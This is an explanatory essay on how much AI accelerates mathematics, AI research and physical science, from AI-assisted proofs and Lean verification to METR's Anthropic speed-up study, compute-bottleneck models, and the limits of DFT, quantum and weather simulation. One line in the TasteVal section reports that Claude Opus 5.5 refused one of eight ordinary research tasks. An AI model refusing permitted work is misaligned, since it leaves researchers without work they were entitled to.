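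On the same day, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often each kind of class group turns up. Class groups arise from number systems that extend the ordinary integers. Quanta Magazine's *Probability and Number Theory Collide — in a Moment* (2023) introduces them with the number 6, which breaks into primes only as 2 × 3 in the ordinary integers but also equals (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5) when the square root of −5 is added. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that a team of AI agents did the work, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer had checked the main theorems.

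AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had solved only nine of the 353 open problems by Paul Erdős that it attempted, or about 2.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*. Scores also rose steeply on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* put the best score at about 10% in early 2025 and 25% that October. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, who had predicted 32% for the end of the year.

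In October, OpenAI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis without needing any new measurements. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that the proof relied on many ideas people had "toyed with" but never managed to put together. Yudkowsky and Soares expect science in general to advance in much this way, though they are most likely to be right about mathematics.

It's harder to say how much faster mathematics as a whole has become. If the Riemann proof would otherwise have come in 2035, as forecast, it arrived roughly nine years early. But that is one problem, and people hear much more about the problems AI solved than about those it failed to solve.

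### Confirmation in a day

Long proofs used to take a long time to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Referees spent about four years on the proof and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to check every step by computer, which finished in 2014.

Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean user writes the theorem and the whole argument in code, and a small program called a kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Readers therefore don't have to trust the person or the AI that wrote the proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), describes this as removing a "trust bottleneck".

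Until recently, translating proofs into code was slow. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to formalise the prime number theorem, first proved in 1896. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to fill in one piece at a time. Alpöge and Claude produced about 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Members of the Lean community certified the proof the next day.

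The kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians meant. Someone has to compare the two, but a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) gave a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, written as part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib, well before anybody had a proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that same statement.

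The invariant subspace problem shows why the comparison matters. Mathematicians had long known counterexamples in Banach spaces, which include Hilbert spaces but also spaces where angles are not defined, so a proof about Banach spaces in general would not have been new. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced the definitions back to confirm that the code was about Hilbert spaces, then ran the proof through three separate checkers.

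Institutions can still be slow to recognize a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, at least two more years and general acceptance before it considers an award. But other mathematicians could use the proof without waiting for the prize. Many have published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof would make all of them unconditional at once. In most sciences, someone else would first have to replicate a new result by repeating the experiment.

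### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using this ability. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for mathematicians' real goal of understanding, and that competing to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms the field.

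Proving a theorem is a useful proxy for understanding it as long as the two go together. Someone who proved a hard theorem by hand nearly always understood why it was true and could explain it to others. Two months after the statement, the Riemann proof separated proof from understanding almost completely. Alpöge said that he had not mastered much of the mathematics in it. Brian Conrad, a mathematician who had supervised the author of a rival, unfinished proof, criticised Alpöge for releasing an argument he did not fully understand (bdnews24, *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician*, 2026). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a computer's approval made it very likely he would accept the proof too, "but I have to do the work" (AP, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

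AI may also shorten that work. Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*. Specialists can divide 76,000 lines among themselves and read them, which nobody could have done with the original. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, and people still have to absorb the ideas at human speed.

So the speed-up of mathematics depends on what counts as the result. Producing a theorem that others can rely on was nearly all thinking and checking, and both have become much faster. But if the result has to include a community of people who know why the theorem is true, the slow step is now their reading. As with AlphaFold's predictions, understanding matters less to people who only want to use the result.

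### How well AI chooses experiments

AI researchers can rarely prove that a new training method works, so they have to train a model with it and measure the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems choose such experiments and learn from them. They kept the details of their eight tasks secret but published one they had decided not to use. That task is to select 500 million tokens (pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as accurately as possible.

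The system being tested only describes each experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the outcome, and the system then designs the next experiment. The system has 40 hours of chip time in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits and through the same coding agent. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for that task.

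Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically reached the same score in less than half the chip time. Only one experiment ran at a time, so this is time saved on a single task and could not have come from using more chips. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ enormously between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

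Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have improved mostly in how quickly they reach a good answer.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested more directly whether thought can replace experiment. They gave models 1,173 descriptions of experiments, along with the earlier scores from the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation between training runs made an error of at least 0.211 unavoidable. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and on the present trend they would close 90% of it around October 2030. Until then, models have to run most experiments to learn the results. In another test, requiring Claude Opus 5.0 to think for longer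 between experiments raised its efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and cost 53% more money, but the uncertainty interval for the efficiency gain includes zero.

Because a fixed coding agent writes the code, the test doesn't measure a system's own coding ability, and a system that chooses experiments well might still write bad code. A researcher who can't see the code may also miss a bug or a useful clue in the logs. Jaffe and Sherburn checked the effect of dividing the work by having Opus 4.8 both choose the experiments and write the code. It was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts, compared with 0.84 when the work was divided, so the division probably distorts the results little, although they did not repeat the check with Opus 5.5.

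Other omissions seem more serious. Nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving, and every task came with a quick, accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the experts could still see their scores, and with only four tasks the fall could be chance. The models also judged random variation less carefully than the best experts, who measured it in their first experiment and ignored any smaller improvement. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required one.

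### How much faster one company works

An AI laboratory does much more than choose experiments. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an 11-week study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Its researchers interviewed staff and examined benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

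From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that AI alone has made the company's research about 1.7 times as fast. Progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace is an increase of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, so even if the 80% is right, the speed-up from AI alone could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6.

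In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had favoured a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The November estimate is much more informative about research because it covers the progress of a whole company. The group also moved its forecasts forward because of it. All of its members now think AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down.

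Outsiders cannot check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence and that METR measured progress by well-specified tests. AI tends to improve fastest on such tests. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but without the details the 80% depends on METR's judgement. thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is also not obvious from the models the public can use.

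Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model reported a far larger effect on their own work, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were literally true, and the company's research went 1.7 times faster, Amdahl's law would imply that the staff's own work had taken up about 45% of the time and that nothing else had sped up. Even infinitely productive staff would then raise the speed-up only to about 1.8. This comparison is rough because people judge their own productivity badly, and because the figure of 12 is recent while the benchmark trend covers a year.

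### Whether computing power sets a ceiling

Computing power is the obvious candidate for the remaining bottleneck. Copies of an AI can propose a million experiments in a day, but chips are needed to run both the experiments and the copies.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI progress could accelerate even if the number of chips stayed the same. Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, which leads to still better software. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each doubling of total research effort improves the software. If each doubling of effort makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, and one doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next takes about 10.7 months and the one after that about 9.5. If each doubling of effort makes the software only 1.7 times as efficient,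 each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, and progress slows down.

The objection is that this loop multiplies thinking but not experiments, so its effect again depends heavily on Jones's θ. If thinking and experiments are equally important, the ceiling is 2 at θ = −1 and 32 at θ = −0.2. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, also predicted "sharply diminishing returns" from limited hardware and slow experiments unless AI became better at choosing what to test (quoted in *TastyBench*, Mahajan et al., 2025).

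Forethought replies that researchers can get more from the chips they have. They can test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one, stop a failing run early and choose better experiments. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. These methods do save compute, and TasteVal measures one of the savings. But some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and researchers can find that out only by testing them on a large model, which takes a lot of compute.

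*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It estimates how strongly the companies shifted towards computing when it became cheaper relative to researchers. This measure, the elasticity of substitution, equals 1 / (1 − θ), so a value below 1 means that θ is negative and there is a ceiling.

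| How Whitfill and Wu measured research computing | Elasticity | Implied θ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | About 2.6 | About 0.6 | No ceiling |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | About 0 | Minus infinity | A strict bottleneck |

Data from the same companies support both answers because computing became much cheaper while full-scale experiments became more expensive. As the price of computing fell, companies bought far more of it for each researcher, which suggests that they could substitute one for the other. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a full-scale experiment rose, and companies did not replace such experiments with people. The estimates also come from only four companies over 11 years, when nearly everything was rising together. Which measure is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small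 models, which cannot be determined from these data.

A later calculation leaves the question almost as open. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with a 2026 economic model by Tom Cunningham and others, including Whitfill and Wu. In that model, AI research becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on a general capability index raises effective research effort by about 17%. Cunningham's group had estimated an increase of only about 9%, but this left out gains from choosing better experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn included those gains, the condition was met for most plausible values, provided that AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, the condition was never met when experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

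METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. This is the most direct evidence on the dispute because it comes from inside a company that is already speeding up, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding also covers only one year, and Anthropic has not yet doubled its old pace, so it can't rule out a ceiling at ten or thirty times that pace.

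### What carries over to chemistry and medicine

Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But Understanding AI considers the possibility that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. For chemistry and medicine, much depends on how long a test takes. A computer can check millions of attempted proofs with certainty while an AI is learning, whereas a clinical trial takes several years to produce one uncertain result. AI could therefore become a superb mathematician through practice long before it had as much practice at choosing drugs, although general reasoning and the existing literature would partly make up for the lack of practice.

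An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can reason well enough for most laboratory problems, at least when somebody can state them precisely. If a field such as chemistry now speeds up much less than mathematics, missing facts, slow tests and poorly defined questions are more likely causes than weak reasoning.

AI research is more like laboratory science than mathematics is, because its experiments cost money and can fail. But those experiments are easier to speed up than a biologist's. A company can often shorten a training run by splitting it across more chips, whereas a second incubator does not make cells divide faster. AI researchers can also try an idea on a smaller model of the same kind, while a biologist who starts with mice is working with a different species from humans. Anthropic's staff also had the best models, knew how to use them and already did nearly all their work on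 computers. A speed-up of 1.7 under those conditions suggests that the same models would at present do less for a typical drug company, except at stages where the delay is mostly analysis or paperwork.

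## Why known physical laws do not give exact predictions

Physicists have known the basic equation for electrons and atoms since 1926, but they can solve it exactly only for the smallest systems. Larger systems require approximations, so the speedup from simulation in chemistry and materials science depends on how good those approximations are and how quickly they improve.

### One equation and too many numbers

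The computational physicist who disputed Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple gave an example of this problem from his own field in 2023. Electrons in a semiconductor or an insulator cannot have energies within a certain range, and the width of that range is called the band gap. It sets the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it. He asked how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any new material to within 1%, given its atoms and their positions.

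The calculation starts from the Schrödinger equation:

Ĥψ = Eψ

E is the energy, and the wavefunction ψ describes the state of all the electrons together. Ĥ adds up the electrons' energy of motion, their attraction to the nuclei and the repulsion between every pair of them. If electrons did not repel each other, a physicist could solve the equation for one electron at a time. Because they do, ψ has to give a separate number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

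Suppose a physicist divides space into a grid with K points in each dimension. One electron has K³ possible positions, so N electrons have K^(3N) possible arrangements, and describing the electrons takes one number for each arrangement. With 10 points per dimension, one electron takes 1,000 numbers and each additional electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a computer with a million times as much memory could handle only two more electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. Describing them takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these numbers repeat, but removing the repeats still leaves about 10^54.

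### Trading accuracy for time

Density functional theory (DFT) avoids the wavefunction by working with the electron density, the average number of electrons around each point. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. The lowest energy of the system is

E₀ = min over ρ of { ∫ V(r) ρ(r) dr + F[ρ] }

Here ρ is the density and V is the pull of the nuclei. F is a universal functional, a rule that turns any density into an energy and is the same for every material. The theory is exact, but nobody has a usable exact formula for one part of F, the exchange–correlation functional, which accounts for the subtler ways electrons avoid one another. The simplest substitute, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas.

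A method that takes more computation, called GW after two quantities in its equations, usually starts from a DFT result and corrects each electron's energy for the way the other electrons shift around it. Computing time grows with the third power of the number of electrons for LDA and with the fourth power for GW. The physicist imagined a 128-core computer that, for a system with 100 outer electrons, takes one minute to run LDA and 100 minutes to run GW.

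| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

A computer ten times as fast could apply GW to only 1.8 times as many electrons in the same time. The timings are illustrative, and a perfect crystal would take less time because its structure repeats, so the calculation has to cover only one small unit. Calculations with large numbers of electrons are needed mainly for impurities, surfaces and disordered materials, which have no such short repeating pattern.

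Errors remain even after all this computing. In the 2006 GW results he cited, the band gap was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison with measured values in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*. LDA typically underestimates gaps by about half. The best DFT functional they considered had an average error of 0.50 electronvolts (eV), and the best version of GW about 0.30 eV. Silicon's gap is about 1.1 eV, and a difference of 0.3 eV can turn a green LED orange-red. The best GW version needed so much computing that they tried it only on crystals with six or fewer atoms in the repeating unit, and it gave a final answer for 101 of 171. The project used several million processor hours.

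Some of the accuracy is luck. The best GW version predicts a band gap of 5.64 eV for diamond, within 3% of the measured 5.5 eV, but it leaves out atomic vibrations, which would lower the result by about 0.4 eV. Another error in the method happens to offset most of the error from this omission.

Measurements can be wrong too. For barium oxide, Großmann and colleagues calculated 4.07 eV, while the experiment in their dataset gave 4.8 eV. Two older experiments had found values near 4.1 eV, and the newer sample showed signs of surface contamination. Even a method accurate to 1% would therefore sometimes appear to fail.

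### How accurate a calculation has to be

The physicist concluded that current methods cannot guarantee an accuracy of 1%, and that nobody should assume an AI could reach it, because mathematics limits how accurate any calculation can be in a given time. Such a limit must exist, but it cannot be inferred from the figure of 10^84, which is the size of the whole wavefunction written out on a grid. A band gap is a single number, and calculating it may not require writing out the whole wavefunction.

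A rough answer can also save many experiments, as he himself pointed out. Suppose a laboratory wants a material whose band gap is within 0.1 eV of a target, and the candidates' gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10 eV. If it picks candidates at random, 2% will be suitable. If it makes only those that a calculation puts exactly on target, about 12% will be suitable with the best DFT functional and 18% with the best GW version, assuming errors with the spread that Großmann and colleagues found. DFT thus cuts the number of experiments about sixfold, while GW adds a much smaller reduction and takes far more computation. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 eV would raise the share to 68%, so better approximations would still help a lot.

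Chemists usually aim for an accuracy of one kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted rate about fivefold. Researchers recently came close to this standard for the FeMo-cofactor, a molecule that many had thought too hard for ordinary computers. It is a cluster of seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom in nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. In the standard simplified model, a complete description of its electrons would take more than 10^35 numbers.

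In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) realised that they didn't need a complete description of the cofactor. It has at least 78,750 competing low-energy states by one count, but most are fairly simple, and the hard part is finding the lowest. They ranked the candidates with hundreds of less demanding calculations, then used the most accurate methods on the best few. They estimate their uncertainty at around 1 kcal/mol, whereas an earlier calculation had been off by about 63 kcal/mol.

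That figure relies on extrapolation, since the lowest upper limit they could guarantee for the energy was nearly 9 kcal/mol above their estimate. The model also leaves out the motion of the atoms and most of the surrounding protein. Still, the advance came largely from an insight about the problem, and plentiful AI reasoning could supply such insights more often.

### What the hardness proofs cover

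Mathematicians have proved that no amount of insight will make every such problem easy, unless some widely held beliefs about computing are wrong. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, studied electrons that hop between the points of a flat grid, with a different magnetic field at each point. They showed that, by choosing the fields, one could encode any problem from a class called QMA in the electrons' lowest energy. QMA contains problems whose answers a quantum computer could check quickly but, most experts believe, could not always find quickly.

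An ordinary computer with an efficient formula for the universal functional F could find that lowest energy, and so solve every problem in QMA. An AI is therefore very unlikely to discover a formula that is fast and accurate for every possible system.

The calculation may be much easier for real materials. The proof relies on magnetic fields arranged to encode a puzzle, and natural materials do not contain such fields. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) gives a hardness result without them, but it leaves open whether F remains hard to compute for the densities that electrons form in their lowest-energy state. The 2007 proof also assumes an accuracy requirement that becomes stricter as the number of electrons grows, while Schuch and Verstraete point out that a fixed accuracy is usually enough in practice.

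A hardness proof describes the worst cases. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) notes that it doesn't show how close the problems people care about are to those cases. Physics also gives a reason to expect the worst cases to be rare in the laboratory. If a material's lowest-energy state is extremely hard to find, the material may never settle into it, as happens in glass, and an experimenter would then measure a different energy.

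In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked at how approximate methods perform on actual molecules. For alkanes (chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached), the computing time of one accurate method grew only in proportion to the length of the chain, and the error per carbon atom stayed the same. This is possible because electrons mostly affect nearby electrons. The methods have more trouble with "strongly correlated" materials, such as high-temperature superconductors, where physicists cannot treat the electrons as moving nearly independently.

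### Learned functionals

DFT has improved since the physicist wrote about it. He thought machine learning mainly made calculations faster, though he allowed that better functionals might make them more accurate. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a functional, Microsoft's Skala. It is a small neural network, with about 385,000 parameters, that replaces the handwritten formula for exchange and correlation. It was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from methods that are slower but more accurate than DFT.

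On a standard collection of chemical problems, Skala had a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol. The best established functional whose computation also grows with the third power of the system's size had an error of 5.6 kcal/mol, and the best whose computation grows with the fourth power had an error of 3.2 kcal/mol. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, Skala's average error was within chemical accuracy, at 0.92 kcal/mol, on the 183 test molecules whose electrons are easiest to describe.

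Skala's training examples contained molecules and single atoms but no solids, so crystals are unlike anything it learned from. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) tested it on crystals in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*. For 15 materials, its average band-gap error was 0.43 eV, compared with 1.41 eV for LDA and 0.44 eV for HSE, a popular functional that needs more computation. But its predicted atomic spacings for ten solids were all too small, by 1% to 2% on average. The researchers suspect this is partly because the training examples included no solids.

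The band-gap comparison also depended on measurements, because Pototschnig and colleagues used atomic positions from experiments, as Großmann and colleagues had done. For a material nobody has made, a program has to predict the positions first, and any error in them affects the calculated gap.

More training data should help, and Skala has already improved with a larger training set, but accurate data for solids is hard to get. One possible source is a neural network that represents the wavefunction. It takes the positions of all the electrons as input and gives the value of ψ, and training adjusts it to make the energy as low as possible. The network's average energy, if calculated correctly, cannot fall below the true lowest energy, so the network can be trained without examples. However, researchers usually have to train it separately for each system, which is slow. Pototschnig and colleagues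 list such networks among the methods that could provide reference data for retraining Skala. Slow calculations would then supply training data for learned functionals, as years of laboratory work did for AlphaFold, but without the need for a laboratory.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer could store the electrons' state in its own quantum state, without writing down 10^84 numbers. But to find the lowest energy, it has to start from a state that already resembles the lowest-energy one. The less the two overlap, the more times it has to repeat the calculation. Lee and colleagues found that the overlap for simple starting states shrank exponentially as they went from clusters with two metal atoms to clusters with eight. For the FeMo-cofactor, it was about one in ten million. Better starting states exist, but an ordinary computer that can find one may also be able to calculate the energy.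 Lee and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence yet of an exponential advantage across chemistry, though quantum computers could still be useful.

Price is another obstacle. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, compared ordinary computers with a projected quantum computer on seven difficult molecular systems. Even the smallest system would need more than a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. At an optimistic price of $7,000 an hour for the quantum computer, ordinary computing was cheaper for six of the seven. For one model of a ruthenium catalyst, the quantum calculation would take about a day and cost $168,000. The ordinary calculation took about 148 hours on a single processor core, which would cost $148 even at a dollar an hour. For the seventh system, the FeMo-cofactor, which computer was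 cheaper depended on the ordinary method they used and how they extrapolated its cost.

Four of the seven ordinary calculations had not reached the target accuracy, so it is uncertain how much computing they would need to reach it. Koh and colleagues also found that some published reference energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, were wrong by up to 20 kcal/mol. A standard method had converged on the wrong state even though it met the usual test for convergence. They found the error by calculating the energy a different way. An AI that ran many simulations would need the same kind of cross-check, or an experiment, to notice such mistakes.

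### Chaos and the weather

Weather forecasters can solve approximate equations for the motion of the air quickly enough, but they never know its present state exactly, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors grow into large ones. If errors doubled every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would extend a forecast by only 20 days. The actual gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that detailed forecasts therefore have a limit of roughly two weeks, however good the measurements are.

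Chaos matters less when researchers want an average. A chemist simulating a liquid cannot predict where a particular molecule will be a microsecond later, but can still calculate the liquid's density, because small changes to the molecules' starting positions barely affect it.

Learned weather models predict the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in decades of past weather. They can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip, while competing physics-based models need a supercomputer, and they are often more accurate. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned models with the main European physics-based system on temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the better one, WeatherNext 2, had an overall error score 25% lower than the physics-based system's.

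AI weather models do not appear to have changed how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Most still get their starting state from the same observations and physics-based processing as the older models, so they start with much the same uncertainty. Their lead over the older models also shrinks as they forecast further ahead. In forecasting the hottest 1% of temperatures, it fell from about 30% at half a day to between 14% and 18% at five days. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that it narrows further over ten days. The AI models seem to make better use of the available information before chaos makes it useless for prediction.

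### Weather that has never happened before

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI weather models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much. Such errors might be expected from models that learn from the past, but these models also each gave a single forecast and were trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If temperatures of 34°C and 42°C are equally likely, that average is 38°C, so the forecast misses a possible record of 42°C even if the model has the probabilities exactly right.

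Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues counted how often a heat record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. This happened for 39% to 45% of records with the physics-based system and for 9% to 21% with the two AI models. Much of that gap arises because the physics-based forecasts are too similar to one another. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's share to between 9% and 16%. The AI models still did better than the corrected forecasts on a score that also counts false alarms.

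Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and found that they beat the physics-based one for heat and cold records, at almost every forecast range and almost regardless of how far the record was broken. For heat, the advantage grew as temperatures went further beyond the old record. For wind, it faded for the most extreme records and the longer forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a different method, which measures how much useful information a single forecast contains, and found that the AI models did better in most cases.

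These results weaken the claim that learned models cannot go beyond their training data, but the test was less demanding than the word "record" suggests. Both ensemble studies defined a record separately for each place and calendar month. A record for London in March might be an ordinary temperature there in May, or in Madrid in March, so the training data probably included similar air. A climate several degrees warmer everywhere would be a harder test.

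### Computational irreducibility

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram argues more generally that AI will never be able to predict everything. He treats every natural process as a computation and argues that many are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find the result is to work through essentially every step. A more intelligent predictor wouldn't help, because in his view no system can perform fundamentally more sophisticated computations than these processes already do.

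Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Some produce patterns so complicated that nobody has found a shortcut for predicting them. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton and tested it on continuing new examples. It did well where the pattern was simple but was only roughly right where the pattern was complicated.

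The experiment shows only that one small network failed to learn the task, and a current AI agent would write a program to run the rule. Wolfram's general argument also rests on a principle that he proposed and nobody has proved. Even if the principle holds, every irreducible system has, by his own account, endless "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects that people can predict with much less work. He thinks science mostly consists of finding these pockets, and the FeMo-cofactor turned out to have one. His argument therefore rules out an AI that answers every question, but it gives no estimate of how many useful questions have shortcuts or how quickly an AI could find them.

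A prediction that requires working through every step can still be fast. A weather model calculates ten days of weather in far less than ten days, and researchers could benefit from any simulation that runs faster than the experiment it replaces. But calculations for electrons are often slower than the experiment. The electrons in a crystal settle into their state almost instantly, and a laboratory that already has a good sample can often measure its band gap in an afternoon, while the most accurate calculation may take thousands of processor hours. In such cases, the calculation saves time mainly when the sample is slow to make.

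## What faster models of atoms leave out

Chemists often want to know how atoms move over time, such as when a crystal melts, a lithium ion crosses a battery or a protein folds. Each of these processes is a long series of small movements, and a simulation using density functional theory (DFT) has to recalculate the electrons' state after every movement. A machine-learned potential skips that calculation and predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each atom, directly from their positions.

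### How a learned potential works

Researchers start by running DFT on many arrangements of atoms and recording the energy of each arrangement and the force on every atom. Then they train a neural network to reproduce those numbers. Most potentials have the form

E = Σᵢ ε(atoms within a distance r of atom i)

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂xᵢ

The network ε assigns each atom an energy based on the types and positions of its neighbours within a cutoff distance r, often about 6 ångströms (Å), which is a little more than the width of two copper atoms side by side. These energies add up to the total energy E, and the force F on an atom follows from how E changes with the atom's position x. "Universal" potentials are trained on structures covering most of the periodic table, sometimes 100 million or more, so a chemist can use one without running DFT first.

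In a molecular dynamics simulation, the computer calculates the forces on the atoms, moves every atom slightly according to Newton's laws, and starts again from the new positions. With the faster models, 100 times as many atoms take about 100 times as much computing, because each atom has a limited number of neighbours. With DFT, they take about a million times as much, because the computing required grows with the cube of the system's size. The faster models' advantage over DFT therefore increases with the size of the system.

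The speedup is large even for small systems. In *ILMlip*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) ran a potential on groups of 144 to 512 atoms at about 445 steps a second, or 2.2 milliseconds a step. The computer that titotal imagined needs a minute, about 27,000 times as long, for one DFT calculation with only 100 outer electrons. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and DFT can reuse part of its answer from the previous step. Potentials also differ greatly in speed. For 10,000 copper atoms, the same ILMlip model ran 920 times faster than MACE-OMAT-0, one of the most widely used potentials.

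Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) say in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* that running density functional theory (DFT) calculations to produce the training data is usually the most resource-intensive part of developing a potential.

### A trillion steps in order

The fastest vibrations in a molecule take about ten femtoseconds, so the computer has to move the atoms in steps of about one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes 10^12 steps, or about 32 years at one millisecond of computing per step. The steps have to run in order because each starts from the positions the previous one produced.

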